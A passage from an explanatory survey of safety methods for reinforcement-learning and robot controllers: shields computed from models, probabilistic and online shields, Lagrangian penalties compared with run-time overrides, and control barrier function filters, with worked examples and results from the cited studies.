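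Some filters need less equipment. In *Embedded Safe Reactive Navigation for Multirotors Systems using Control Barrier Functions*, Misyats, Harms and colleagues (2025) built one into a widely used open-source autopilot. It uses no map, only about 100 distance readings from an onboard sensor. At each step it solves a small optimisation problem that the autopilot's own hardware can handle. In flight tests, the filter prevented collisions even when the experimenters deliberately sent the quadrotor dangerous commands.

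The argument about obstacle positions is weaker, because the edited policy also needs that information for its grid of distances. In the tests on real Crazyflies, the experimenters supplied the obstacles' positions in advance, and groups of four quadrotors crossed a room between columns. The base policy hit obstacles, while the edited policy brought every quadrotor to its goal in the flights shown. The paper gives no collision rate for the real flights.

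An engineer who edits activations instead of filtering commands loses the check on the final command, and with it a guarantee that holds under stated assumptions. Those assumptions can be hard to meet. Misyats and colleagues point out that a quadrotor with a narrow field of view can always drift into something it has not seen, and their filter only discourages flying outside that view. But an engineer can test such assumptions. With activation editing, the command still goes to the rotors if the classifier misses a dangerous situation or the later layers respond badly to the edited activations.

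Das and colleagues compared their method only with other ways of editing activations. They did not run a barrier-function filter on the 2,600 configurations, so their results don't show whether it would have prevented the crashes in the 425 runs where editing failed, or how many more robots it would have kept from reaching their goals.

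## Shields computed in advance from a model

Unlike an activation edit, a shield checks every action against a list of permitted actions that engineers compute from a model before the agent runs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted shields to learning agents from earlier versions for conventional controllers.

### Building a shield

Engineers build a shield in five steps:

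1. They write a finite model of the environment that lists, for each state and action, every state that could come next.
2. They write the requirement as a small automaton that follows the run and enters an error state when a step breaks the requirement.
3. They combine the model and the automaton into a safety game. The agent picks an action, the environment picks any outcome the model allows, and the agent loses if the automaton ever enters its error state.
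4. They mark the error states as lost, then mark every state in which each available action could lead to a lost state. They repeat this until a round marks nothing new. The remaining states form the winning region.
5. In each winning state, the shield permits exactly those actions whose every possible outcome is in the winning region.

Nobody has to believe that the environment is hostile. Treating it as an opponent is a way to cover the worst case.

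The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety, such as a drone's destination. It can also be coarse and include outcomes that never happen in reality, but it must include every outcome that can happen.

### A cart and a wall

A cart is d cells from a wall and moves at speed v, which is 0, 1 or 2. At each step it brakes (v falls by 1), holds its speed or accelerates (v rises by 1), but v never leaves that range. It then moves v cells towards the wall. If d falls below 0, the cart has crashed.

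At (0, 2), touching the wall at full speed, the cart can hold its speed or brake to 1. Either way it moves at least one cell and crashes, so the first round of step 4 marks (0, 2) as lost. The second round looks for states in which every action leads to a crash or to (0, 2), and finds none. The search stops there, and the shield permits these actions:

| Cells to the wall | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 |
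|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | hold | brake | none (lost) |
| 1 | hold, accelerate | brake, hold | brake |
| 2 | hold, accelerate | brake, hold | brake |
| 3 or more | hold, accelerate | brake, hold, accelerate | brake, hold |

The shield forbids accelerating at (2, 1) because that would take the cart to (0, 2), where a crash is unavoidable. A check that blocked only immediate crashes would match this table, except that it would permit accelerating at (2, 1) and holding at (2, 2), which both lead to (0, 2).

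The environment has no choices in this game because the cart always moves exactly v cells. Suppose instead that the floor may be wet and a moving cart may slide one extra cell. Then (1, 2) is also lost, because a cart that brakes to speed 1 might still travel two cells. The shield must forbid accelerating from speed 1 unless the wall is at least five cells away, compared with three on a dry floor. This limit is the same however rare slides are, because the game contains no probabilities.

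### Requirements that depend on the past

"Never crash" depends only on the cart's current state, so its automaton needs only one good state and an error state. Alshiekh and colleagues give an example that needs memory. A water tank holds up to 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Each second, 1 to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out whether the valve is open or not. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds.

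The automaton for this requirement records how recently the valve changed. Combining it with the model of the water level gives a game with 602 states. The resulting shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because closing it could lower the level by 3 litres. Both thresholds follow from the three-second rule and the flow rates, so the engineers did not have to write them down. The computation took less than a second.

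### Offering safe actions or correcting a choice

At (2, 1), a shield that acts before the agent chooses offers it "brake" and "hold". A shield that acts after the agent chooses allows either of those actions and replaces "accelerate" with one of them.

A shield that offers a list of safe actions lets the agent pick the one it values most. This requires a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, and Könighofer and colleagues (2025) point out that several common algorithms have versions that do. A shield that instead corrects the agent's choice works with any policy, including one that has finished training and has no information about the shield.

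A shield that corrects unsafe actions needs a rule for choosing the safe action to substitute. Alshiekh and colleagues have the agent rank several actions, and the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one. If none of the ranked actions is safe, the shield uses another safe action.

When a shield corrects an action during training, the designer must also decide what the agent should learn about the action it proposed but never carried out. The designer can punish the proposal or credit it with the reward that the substitute earned. Crediting the proposal gives the agent no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. Because the agent may still propose some even if it is punished, Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield on after training.

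Later experiments support that advice. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake, some with a shield and some without. In most experiments, agents trained with a shield behaved less safely once it was removed than agents trained without one. This happened even when the shielded agents had received negative rewards for the actions that the shield blocked.

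### The guarantee and its assumptions

A shielded agent is safe on every trajectory, whatever its policy. The proof is by induction. The agent starts in the winning region. Every state there has at least one permitted action, because step 4 removed the states that had none. Every possible outcome of a permitted action is also in the region. So the agent never leaves the region, which contains no error states, and always has a permitted action.

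The shield is also maximally permissive, which means no other shield with the same guarantee permits an action that this one blocks. Any action it blocks could lead to a lost state, from which the environment could force a violation. Brorholt and colleagues note that there is exactly one such shield for each model and requirement. But it is only as permissive as its model allows, so the wet-floor shield blocks accelerating at (4, 1) even when the floor is dry.

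The guarantee depends on three assumptions.

The shield's guarantee holds only if the model includes every outcome that can happen. A shield computed for a dry floor permits accelerating at (3, 1). If the floor is wet, the cart may slide an extra cell to (0, 2), where no shield can stop it from crashing. In the formal game, an outcome outside the model counts as a win for the agent, so the proof does not cover what happens afterwards.

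**The shield must receive the true state.** If the distance sensor reads one cell too many, a cart at (2, 1) appears to be at (3, 1), and the shield lets it accelerate. An engineer who knows about the error can permit only actions that are safe in every state the reading could represent, which slows the cart. However, planning with incomplete observations can take a great deal of computation. For the related task of reaching a goal while avoiding bad states, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs* cites a proof that the worst-case computing time grows exponentially, although practical solvers often do much better.

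**The agent must start in the winning region.** No shield can save a cart that starts at (0, 2), but computing the winning region shows this in advance. If a running agent still ends up outside the region, Könighofer and colleagues (2025) recommend a fallback such as braking or landing.

### The first experiments

In 2017, Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on five small tasks. The shielded agents broke none of the specified rules, during training or afterwards.

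| Task | Rule | Time to compute the shield | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9 × 9 grid | No crashes; at most two consecutive steps on a bomb | 2 s | Faster |
| Robot on a 15 × 9 grid | No crashes into walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 s | Faster; best path found with only one shield design |
| Simulated car driving round a block | No crashes into walls | 2 s | Faster |
| Submarine in the Atari game Seaquest | Surface before oxygen runs out; don't surface early without divers | Not reported | No change |
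| Water tank | The rules described above | Under 1 s | Same final policy, reached sooner |

*Results from Alshiekh and colleagues.*

The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. The paper plots rewards but doesn't report how many violations the unshielded agents committed, so it doesn't show how many the shields prevented.

Learning probably sped up because the shielded agents spent less time on crashes and restarts and could learn about several actions from a single correction. But a shield could leave the agent with a worse policy. On the larger grid, the agent found the best path only when it ranked three actions and received no punishment for unsafe ones.

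These tasks were easy to model. The car's shield needed only one input, which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The Seaquest agent took the screen image as input, but its shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator, so the experiment did not test the assumption that observations are correct.

### How the game grows

The search for lost states takes time proportional to the size of the game, but the game grows exponentially with the number of variables in the model. Brorholt and colleagues faced this problem with a line of ten cars, in which nine agents each had to keep a safe distance from the car in front. A single shield for all nine would have to cover every combination of the cars' speeds and distances.

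They computed a separate shield for each car instead, using only its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. At first this failed, because a car can't stop the one behind from hitting it, and after a crash it can't control its distance from the car in front. So no safe shield existed for any car with another behind it. They solved this by letting each car's shield assume that the car behind would not hit that car, which the rear car's own shield guaranteed. In their case studies, this approach cut the computation time from hours to seconds, and the agents did not need to communicate while driving.

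When a system has continuous positions and speeds, no algorithm can compute the maximally permissive shield in every case, as the 2022 survey by Könighofer and colleagues explains. Engineers usually divide the continuous space into cells and compute a shield for those. This shield is still safe, but it may block actions that a finer division would permit.

### Random environments

Treating every possible outcome as if it will happen sometimes leaves no winning states at all. A drone can't rule out a collision if other aircraft may do anything, for example. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore used a model with probabilities. For each action, they computed the risk of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, assuming that the agent made the safest possible choices afterwards. The shield permits an action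 only if

δ × (risk of this action) ≤ (lowest risk of any available action),

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 1, the agent may take only the safest action, and with δ = 0 it may take any. With δ = 0.5, it may take up to twice the lowest available risk. This means 2% where the safest action carries a 1% risk, but 40% where the safest carries 20%. The rule always leaves at least one action, but it sets no fixed limit on the risk.

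Even a fixed limit on the risk after each action doesn't cap the total risk over a run, as in the example of the agent that takes a 10% risk four times. Jansen and colleagues mention a stricter version that assumes the agent will make the worst possible choices later. This gives a firm limit on the total risk but may leave the agent with no permitted action.

Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. They first estimated how the ghosts move by watching them in small mazes. Leaving out the dots, which don't affect safety, reduced the model from about 10^50 states to 10^12 in one maze. That was still too many to analyse at once, so they considered each ghost separately and looked only ten steps ahead, which meant checking many models of about a million states each.

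| Maze | Ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Episodes won without a shield | Episodes won with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 10 minutes | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 18 minutes | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1 hour | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 5.5 hours | 0% | 0% |

*Share of training episodes won, from Jansen and colleagues. Times are for one processor core.*

An episode ended only when Pac-Man cleared the maze or a ghost caught it, so even with the shield, ghosts caught it in 16% of episodes in the smallest maze and in every episode in the largest. With three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead wasn't enough to keep them from surrounding Pac-Man. The shield did delay capture, which raised the average score in the largest maze from −129 to 340.

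Looking further ahead would take more computation and compound any errors in the estimated ghost movements. The shield also cannot consider the whole future, because in a random environment the chance of an eventual violation is often 100%.

Accepting a small risk can make the agent more useful. Könighofer and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated drone to deliver a package in gusty wind, using shields that limited the risk over the next 20 steps to 0%, 3% or 5%. Lower limits led to fewer crashes during training. But the 0% shield forced the drone to take a long detour around a building, while the other two let it fly between the buildings at a slightly greater distance from the walls. With those two shields, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than with the 0% shield or no shield.

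### Computing the shield while the agent runs

A shield computed in advance covers every state in the model, including many the agent will never visit. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues instead compute the risks while the agent runs. When a robot enters a corridor, for example, it makes no decisions until it reaches the other end. The shield uses this time to compute which turns will be safe there, allowing for every way other robots might move in the meantime.

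This makes larger or changing environments manageable, but the method has no upper limit on its computing time. The agent may reach the end of the corridor before the computation finishes, so the method is suitable only where waiting is safe, as it usually is for a delivery robot that can stop but not for a quadrotor in a gust of wind. The shield also checks only a limited number of steps ahead, so it may let the agent into a situation where every action is risky.

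In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021), Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues used the game emulator to look ahead instead of writing a model. They wrote 42 safety properties for 31 Atari games and found that the best available agents violated most of them. Their shield made the agents safer overall. However, few agents outside computer games have an exact copy of their environment to search.

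### Requirements that change during a run

A robot exploring an unfamiliar building discovers obstacles as it goes, and each one changes the set of unsafe states. Recomputing the shield every time is slow. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) do most of the computation beforehand. They divide the area the robot can see into cells and compute one shield for each cell, assuming that the cell contains an obstacle. With 400 cells, they need 400 shields, instead of the 2^400 needed to have one for every combination of obstacles.

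When the robot sees obstacles in several cells, the method keeps only the actions that all the corresponding shields permit. This can leave no permitted action, for example when one obstacle requires the robot to turn left and another requires it to turn right. The method therefore removes such states, along with any others from which the robot can't avoid them, as in step 4. This removal finishes sooner than a full computation would because it starts with far fewer actions.

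Obstacles may also lie just out of sight, so the shield treats the edge of the visible area as a wall. The robot keeps using its old shield until it reaches a state that the new one can handle. These two rules guarantee safety as long as the obstacles don't move.

Corsi and colleagues tested three cell sizes on a simulated wheeled robot. Preparation took about 3 minutes with the largest cells and 19 with the smallest. On 70 random navigation problems, updating the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, up to five times faster than computing a new one. But each step in the robot's model lasts only 0.1 seconds, so a real robot would often have to wait for its shield to update. The simulated robot also sometimes got stuck because it couldn't make progress without breaking the rule.

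*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of getting stuck. Its shield can adapt to new requirements or to a failed motor. It can also enforce goals such as "keep returning to the charging station" by raising the probability of actions that make progress towards them. An operator can adjust how much the shield favours these actions while the robot runs, for example when the battery is low.

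### Limits on speed and acceleration

The cart's shield worked because the state included speed. A model that recorded only position would classify every cell in front of the wall as safe, so the shield could not distinguish a parked cart from one about to crash. Enforcing limits on acceleration, or on jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), requires still more information in the state.

Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, obtain this information from recent positions. Two positions give a speed, three give an acceleration and four give a jerk. If s is the position, the acceleration at step t is

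s(t) − 2s(t − 1) + s(t − 2),

with time measured in steps. The shield needs to store only two positions to enforce a limit on acceleration, because the action it is checking supplies the third. In general, a limit that involves k + 1 positions requires a memory of k, and Cano and colleagues prove that some tasks can't be done with less.

Such limits can make a state unsafe even when the vehicle can physically stop. Suppose the cart could stop immediately from speed 2, but doing so would injure a passenger. If a rule limits braking to one unit per step, (0, 2) is unsafe again, this time because of the rule rather than the brakes.

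The number of possible histories grows quickly with their length. To search fewer of them, Cano and colleagues handle the limits in order. They first find the positions from which the car can avoid the wall, then consider speeds only at those positions, then accelerations only at the remaining speeds, and so on. This gives the same shield as a search through all histories.

The researchers tested the step-by-step method on a simulated car moving on a two-dimensional grid, using a laptop and a 60-second timeout. On a 20 × 20 grid with five limits, the standard method took 52.8 seconds and 4.7 gigabytes of memory, while the step-by-step method took 2.5 seconds and 0.13 gigabytes. On a grid of about 65,000 positions with four limits, only the step-by-step method finished in time, in 24.3 seconds. The saving depends on how many histories the early limits rule out. When the researchers let the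 car go faster on the same large grid and loosened the limits, the early limits ruled out nothing, and every method ran out of time.

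## A training penalty and an override given the same constraint

Engineers who have no model from which to compute a shield can still use Lagrangian training. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) compares this training with a run-time override, giving both the same limit on how far each of four simulated machines may tilt. The Lagrangian agent often broke the limit on two of the machines, but its best version almost never did on the other two.

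### Putting a price on violations

Let J(π) be the expected reward of a policy π, J_c(π) its expected cost and d the budget. Lagrangian training combines them into a single quantity to maximise:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

For a fixed penalty weight λ, the term λd is the same for every policy. Maximising L therefore means maximising the expected total of the penalised reward r − λc.

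That leaves the choice of λ. Let g(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy reaches at a given λ. A policy within the budget has a cost no higher than d, so its L is at least as high as its reward. This means g(λ) can never be lower than the best reward available within the budget, and the most informative λ is the one that makes g(λ) smallest. Kushwaha and colleagues give the slope of g as d − J_c, so a step downhill is

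λ ← λ + α(J_c − d),

where α is the step size and λ is reset to zero if it would become negative.

Suppose the budget is 25 per episode, α is 0.02 and λ starts at zero.

| Update | Measured cost | Cost minus budget | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | +35 | 0 + 0.02 × 35 = 0.70 |
| 2 | 40 | +15 | 0.70 + 0.02 × 15 = 1.00 |
| 3 | 20 | −5 | 1.00 − 0.02 × 5 = 0.90 |

### Why the penalty lags and oscillates

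At the second update, λ rose even though the cost had already fallen by a third. The penalty weight λ is a running sum of past excesses, so it keeps rising until the cost is back at the budget. The penalty is strongest at that point, which makes the agent more cautious than necessary. The cost then falls well below the budget, and λ slowly declines until it is too weak to stop the cost from climbing again.

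Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, plotted this cycle for a simulated four-legged robot and found that λ trailed the cost by a quarter of a cycle. Badly tuned integral controllers, which react only to accumulated error, produce the same pattern. The standard remedy, PID control, adds a term for the current error and another for how fast the error is changing. Adding 0.02 times the current excess to each λ in the table gives 1.40, 1.30 and 0.80, so the penalty now starts to ease at the second update, while the cost is falling but still over budget. The rate-of-change term raises the penalty when the cost is climbing quickly, even before the cost reaches the budget.

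Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, made two further changes. They start the budget at the agent's current cost and tighten it smoothly to the real limit, which avoids an abrupt correction early in training. They also keep a running estimate of other influences on the cost, such as changes in the policy, and adjust λ to cancel them. They tested the method on simulated cars that push a box to a goal (CarPush) or drive to one (RacecarGoal) while avoiding hazards.

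| Task and learning algorithm | Classical update | PID | Zhang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarPush, PPO | 68.5% | 62.4% | 42.2% |
| CarPush, TRPO | 54.9% | 44.8% | 29.1% |
| CarPush, TD3 | 80.9% | 70.5% | 40.6% |
| RacecarGoal, PPO | 80.9% | 72.3% | 47.1% |
| RacecarGoal, TRPO | 64.3% | 49.3% | 34.0% |
| RacecarGoal, TD3 | 75.3% | 73.3% | 71.2% |

*Violation rates during training, from Zhang and colleagues. The rate appears to be the share of cost measurements above the budget, not the share of steps with an unsafe event.*

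The new method had the lowest rate in every row, but even its best result was over budget for 29% of training. Its advantage on RacecarGoal almost disappeared with TD3. The method still depends on tuning. With PPO on RacecarGoal, changing one setting from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate from 20% to 70%.

Another remedy is to restrict each change to the policy. Constrained Policy Optimization, which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, looks for the best small update whose predicted cost is within the budget. Kushwaha and colleagues reproduce its guarantee, which is that the true expected cost exceeds the budget by at most

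√(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)².

Here δ limits the size of the update, γ is the discount on future costs, and ε is the largest expected change in cost, in any state, from taking one action under the new policy instead of the old one. With typical-looking values of δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the permitted excess is about 1,400 times ε. The updates may do much better in practice, but the bound alone is a weak guarantee. Stooke and colleagues note that simple Lagrangian methods did as well or better in an earlier benchmark.

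### What a zero duality gap promises

Under mild conditions, such as finitely many states and actions, the smallest value of g(λ) equals the highest reward that any policy can earn within the budget, a property called a zero duality gap. In principle, a penalty with the right λ can therefore replace the constraint without loss.

For example, suppose an assistant can process an invoice quickly, earning a reward of 10 but breaking one rule, or carefully, earning 6 and breaking none. The budget is an average of 0.25 broken rules per invoice. The best policy within the budget is to process a random quarter of invoices quickly, for an average reward of 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7. At λ = 4, quick processing is worth 10 − 4 = 6 after the penalty, the same as careful processing, so g(4) = 6 + 4 × 0.25 = 7. This equals the best average reward within the budget, so the duality gap is zero.

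But the correct penalty weight, λ = 4, doesn't determine the right policy, because every mixture of quick and careful processing then earns the same penalised reward. That includes "always quick", which breaks four times as many rules as the budget allows. The best policy is "always quick" at λ = 3.9 and "always careful" at λ = 4.1, so a learning algorithm can swing between the two as λ moves around 4, even if it finds the best policy for each λ.

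Neural networks often don't find the best policy, and the result doesn't cover the policies an agent tries during training. Kushwaha and colleagues warn that the basic method doesn't guarantee that the constraint is strictly satisfied until training converges. The convergence proofs also assume that λ changes more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues point out that the agent may therefore go through many policies that violate the constraint before training converges.

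Even after training converges perfectly, the invoice assistant breaks the rule on a quarter of invoices, because the budget limits only the average. Whenever λ settles above zero, the best policy uses the whole budget, because it could get more reward by using any part that was left.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often trained agents exceeded a cost limit of 25 in a simulated swimming task. With PID control, the PPO agent's average cost was 22.44, within the limit, but its violation rate was 28.0%. The TRPO agent had a lower average cost, 21.34, but a higher violation rate, 37.9%. Their own method reduced the rates to 14.2% and 12.2%. They state that their theory covers the policy's expected cost and doesn't establish safety in individual episodes.

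### One tilt limit, enforced in two ways

The agents in the study by Haroon and colleagues choose how hard to push and how long to hold that push before choosing again. Longer holds reduce sensing, computing and communication, so the experimenters judged performance mainly by the average hold time. Long holds are also dangerous, because nothing corrects the machine during them. A conventional controller with a fixed interval equal to the agent's average lost control of each of the three smaller machines after an average of 1.1 to 2.4 seconds.

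Before each action, the override predicts the tilt at the end of the hold:

predicted tilt = q + τq̇ + ½τ²q̈.

Here q is the current tilt, q̇ its rate of change, q̈ its acceleration according to a simplified model, and τ the hold time. The tilt limits are 8.6° for an upright pendulum, 12° for a pole balanced on a cart, and 9.6° for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. A position limit can also trigger the override for the cart and the quadrotor.

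If a pendulum is at rest with a tilt of 4° and the motor applies no torque, gravity accelerates it at 60 degrees per second squared. If this action is held for 0.4 seconds, the predicted tilt is 4 + 4.8 = 8.8°, so the override intervenes. If it is held for 0.2 seconds, the predicted tilt is 4 + 1.2 = 5.2°, so the action goes ahead.

The backup is a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller that calculates its corrective action by multiplying each deviation from the target state by a weight computed in advance. It acts for the shortest allowed interval, 0.05 seconds for the pendulum, and then the agent chooses again.

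The same prediction and limit applied to the Lagrangian agent. When the prediction exceeded the limit, however, the action went ahead and the agent's reward fell by λ. The budget and the step size for λ were both 0.01.

| Machine | Violations, best checkpoint | Violations, final model | Average hold, Lagrangian | Average hold, override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 7.95% | 43.49% | 0.304 s | 0.385 s |
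| Cart-pole | 0.00% | 0.26% | 0.149 s | 0.308 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 35.40% | 59.35% | 0.188 s | 0.281 s |
| 12-state quadrotor | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.312 s | 0.302 s |

*Violations are the Lagrangian agent's, as a share of executed steps on which the actual tilt exceeded the limit. Hold times are for the best checkpoints. Averages over three training runs, or one run for the 12-state quadrotor, from Haroon and colleagues.*

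The best checkpoint is the saved version with the highest average reward per step. The paper gives the override agent's violation rate as zero in every row, "by construction". An episode continues after a violation until the tilt reaches 60° for the pendulum or 30° for the planar quadrotor, so a violation is not a crash.

The three runs behind the average for the final pendulum models differed widely, with a standard deviation of 48.55 percentage points. Given that mean and standard deviation, one run must have been above 95% and another below 16%. The same training procedure therefore produced one agent that was almost always over the limit and another that was mostly within it.

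The override also improved performance. When the experimenters trained agents without it, the average hold fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on the pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 on the cart-pole and from 0.281 to 0.222 on the planar quadrotor. The quadrotor's horizontal position error roughly tripled. Haroon and colleagues suggest that an agent with a backup can commit to long holds during training, while an agent facing only a penalty has to be more cautious.

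The override agent also had a heavy training penalty, losing 100 points of reward every time the backup stepped in, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the override. The Lagrangian penalty weight, λ, changed in small steps. If the measured cost is the share of steps that fail the check, λ can rise by at most 0.0099 per update and would need more than 10,000 updates to go from zero to 100. The runs without the override also dropped the 100-point penalty, so they can't show whether the override or the penalty helped more.

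The settings favoured the override agent in another way. The experimenters chose the reward for long holds based on the override agent's results, then used the same value for the Lagrangian agent. They also used the classical update for λ, without the PID terms that reduce oscillation. The results are good evidence against this Lagrangian agent, but a better-tuned one might have done much better on the pendulum and the planar quadrotor.

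### Where the penalty was enough

On the cart-pole, the best Lagrangian checkpoints had a violation rate that rounds to 0.00%. They achieved this by acting about twice as often as the override agent, which lowered their performance.

The final models' violation rate of 0.26%, or about one violation every 385 steps, is compatible with most episodes ending in a violation. A cart-pole episode ends as soon as the tilt passes the constraint's 12° limit, so it can contain at most one violation. At the final models' average hold of 0.121 seconds, a full 50-second episode has about 410 steps. The paper reports that many of these episodes ended early.

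The 12-state quadrotor, which moves and rotates in three dimensions, gives the strongest evidence for Lagrangian training. The Lagrangian agent never exceeded the limit in the 100 test episodes, and it held its actions slightly longer than the override agent. The override never activated in normal flight. When the experimenters trained an agent without the override, the average hold stayed about the same (0.310 seconds), but a measure of the drone's tilt roughly doubled.

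The 12-state result came from a single training run with a different learning algorithm. On the three smaller machines, the Lagrangian agents used a deep Q-network (DQN), which scores a fixed list of actions and picks the best. The 12-state agent used soft actor-critic (SAC), which outputs continuous commands and earns a bonus for varying them. Haroon and colleagues credit that bonus with keeping the agent away from the limit. On the smaller machines, SAC agents trained with the override almost never triggered it, whereas DQN agents sometimes did. The difference between 35.40% and zero may therefore be due as much to the learning algorithm as to the machine. Testing a Lagrangian SAC agent on the planar quadrotor would help separate the two effects.

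### What the proposition proves

The study's main proposition concerns V, a weighted sum of squares and products of the machine's deviations from its target state. It states when V can't increase while the backup holds a command for the shortest interval. A numerical check confirms that the condition is met on the three smaller machines. The proof has several limits, most of which the paper states:

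- It uses a linear model, which is accurate only near the target state. A companion result for the full equations covers a very small region. For the planar quadrotor, it would include a tilt of at most about 0.5° even if everything else were perfect, and it assumes continuous corrections.
- The backup must not ask for more force than the motors can supply.
- V can fall while the tilt rises. A pendulum that is nearly upright but turning quickly will tilt further as it slows down.
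- On the 12-state quadrotor the condition fails. In the linear model, holding the backup's command for 0.04 seconds lets some deviations grow by about 19% per step. A shorter interval or a redesigned backup could restore the proof.

The proposition also doesn't cover actions that pass the check and never reach the backup, and some of these can break the limit. Suppose the pendulum is at rest at 3.8° and the agent applies no torque for 0.4 seconds. The predicted angle is 8.4°, under the limit of 8.6°, so the action goes ahead. But the prediction assumes constant acceleration, and gravity accelerates the pendulum more as it tips. The pendulum reaches about 9.3° under the study's equation of motion. At the speed it is then moving, the backup's formula requires 3.4 newton-metres of torque, but the motor is limited to 2, so the proposition no longer applies.

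"Zero by construction" is therefore too strong. The backup could still recover in this example, and the paper describes the agents as safe in all its evaluations, so the true violation rate may well be zero or close to it. An exact solution of the same linear model would have caught this case.

The experimenters also measured how often each agent's proposed action failed the check, which is a fairer comparison. At the best checkpoints, the Lagrangian agent failed on 6.21% of steps on the pendulum and 35.45% on the planar quadrotor, while the override agent failed on 0.37% and 1.96%. The override agent did better on this measure too, although the backup helped by returning it to easier states.

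The override acts more often when the real machine differs from the model. With a pendulum 30% lighter than the model assumed, it acted on 30% of steps. With a constant disturbance equal to a quarter of the motor's maximum torque, it acted on 89% of steps, and the average hold fell to 0.079 seconds. Every episode ran to the end, which for a pendulum means only that the tilt stayed below 60°.

### Learning which manoeuvres are safe

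The override needs a physical model and a backup controller. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) tested a shield that needs neither. It starts from written rules about whether a single step is safe and learns the longer-term consequences from experience.

The agent drives through a simulated city grid and chooses among "options", manoeuvres of several steps. Each takes the agent to the next intersection in one of four directions. In half of the episodes it is school time, and pedestrians block the shortest route.

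A neural network, called a critic, estimates the probability that the agent will complete an option safely. For an option with three steps whose safety probabilities are 1, 0.9 and 0.5, that probability is 1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. After each step, the critic moves its estimate towards the safety probability of that step multiplied by its estimate for the rest of the option, so it doesn't need the whole route in advance.

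The shield then multiplies the policy's probability of choosing each option by the option's estimated safety, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the policy is equally likely to choose two options with safety estimates of 0.9 and 0.1, the shielded agent chooses them 90% and 10% of the time. The chance of an unsafe manoeuvre falls from 50% to 18%.

Ascari and colleagues compared the shield with a Lagrangian agent that used the same options. They counted violations over 500,000 training steps and averaged the counts over ten runs.

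| Map | Reduction, critic learned during the run | Reduction, critic trained beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Large, with a zone that is always forbidden | 83% | Near-zero violations |
| Small, with a 30% chance per step of repeating the previous move | 80% | 99% |

*Reduction in total violations relative to the Lagrangian agent, from Ascari and colleagues.*

The middle column is the fairer comparison, because a critic trained beforehand has already learned from separate experience. On the small map, even the shield whose critic learned during the run had 75% fewer violations than a version that checked only the next step. Looking further ahead helps there because an agent that brakes just before reaching the pedestrians may not stop in time.

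The Lagrangian agent's tuning runs show how hard it can be to set a penalty. With a budget of zero, λ can never fall, because the cost is never below the budget. On the large map, the agent trained with a step size of 0.01 reached the goal but committed 817 violations. A step size of 0.15 reduced violations to 206, but the agent's return, its discounted reward for reaching the goal, fell to zero. The penalty had probably become so large that the agent learned to avoid the journey. With the setting chosen for the main comparison, the agent reached the goal and committed 773 violations.

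If the main runs had a similar count, an 83% reduction would still leave roughly 130 violations. Some of these are unavoidable while the critic is learning, since it can't recognise a dangerous manoeuvre before it has relevant experience. The experiments also assumed correct rules and noise-free sensors. Even a well-trained critic only makes dangerous options unlikely, because its output formula never gives a probability of exactly zero.

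## Barrier-function filters on robot arms

Action filters based on control barrier functions only adjust the policy's command, whereas the tilt override handed control to a backup. Engineers have recently added these filters to robot arms controlled by large neural networks. The two best-documented filters prevent most collisions, but collisions still occurred in about 9% of simulated episodes with one filter and about 31% with the other.

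### The barrier condition

Let x be the state of the robot and its surroundings, and let b(x) be a function that is zero or positive exactly when x is safe. For an arm near a wall, b can be the distance to the wall minus a safety margin. The aim is to keep b(x) ≥ 0 at all times.

Forbidding every action that lowers b would achieve this, but the arm could then never move closer to anything. The condition that Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, present as the modern form lets b fall, but more slowly as it approaches zero. In its simplest version, it is

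ḃ ≥ −αb,

where ḃ is the rate of change of b and α is a positive constant. At b = 0 the condition requires ḃ ≥ 0, so b can't become negative. More exactly, b(t) is always at least b(0)e^(−αt), which stays positive if b starts positive. If a disturbance does push the robot out of the safe set, b is negative and the condition requires it to rise, which brings the robot back.

At each step, the filter finds the action u that minimises

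‖u − u_policy‖² subject to ḃ(x, u) ≥ −αb(x).

For most robot models, ḃ depends linearly on u, so the filter's optimisation problem is a quadratic program, which computers can solve in milliseconds. If the policy's action already meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

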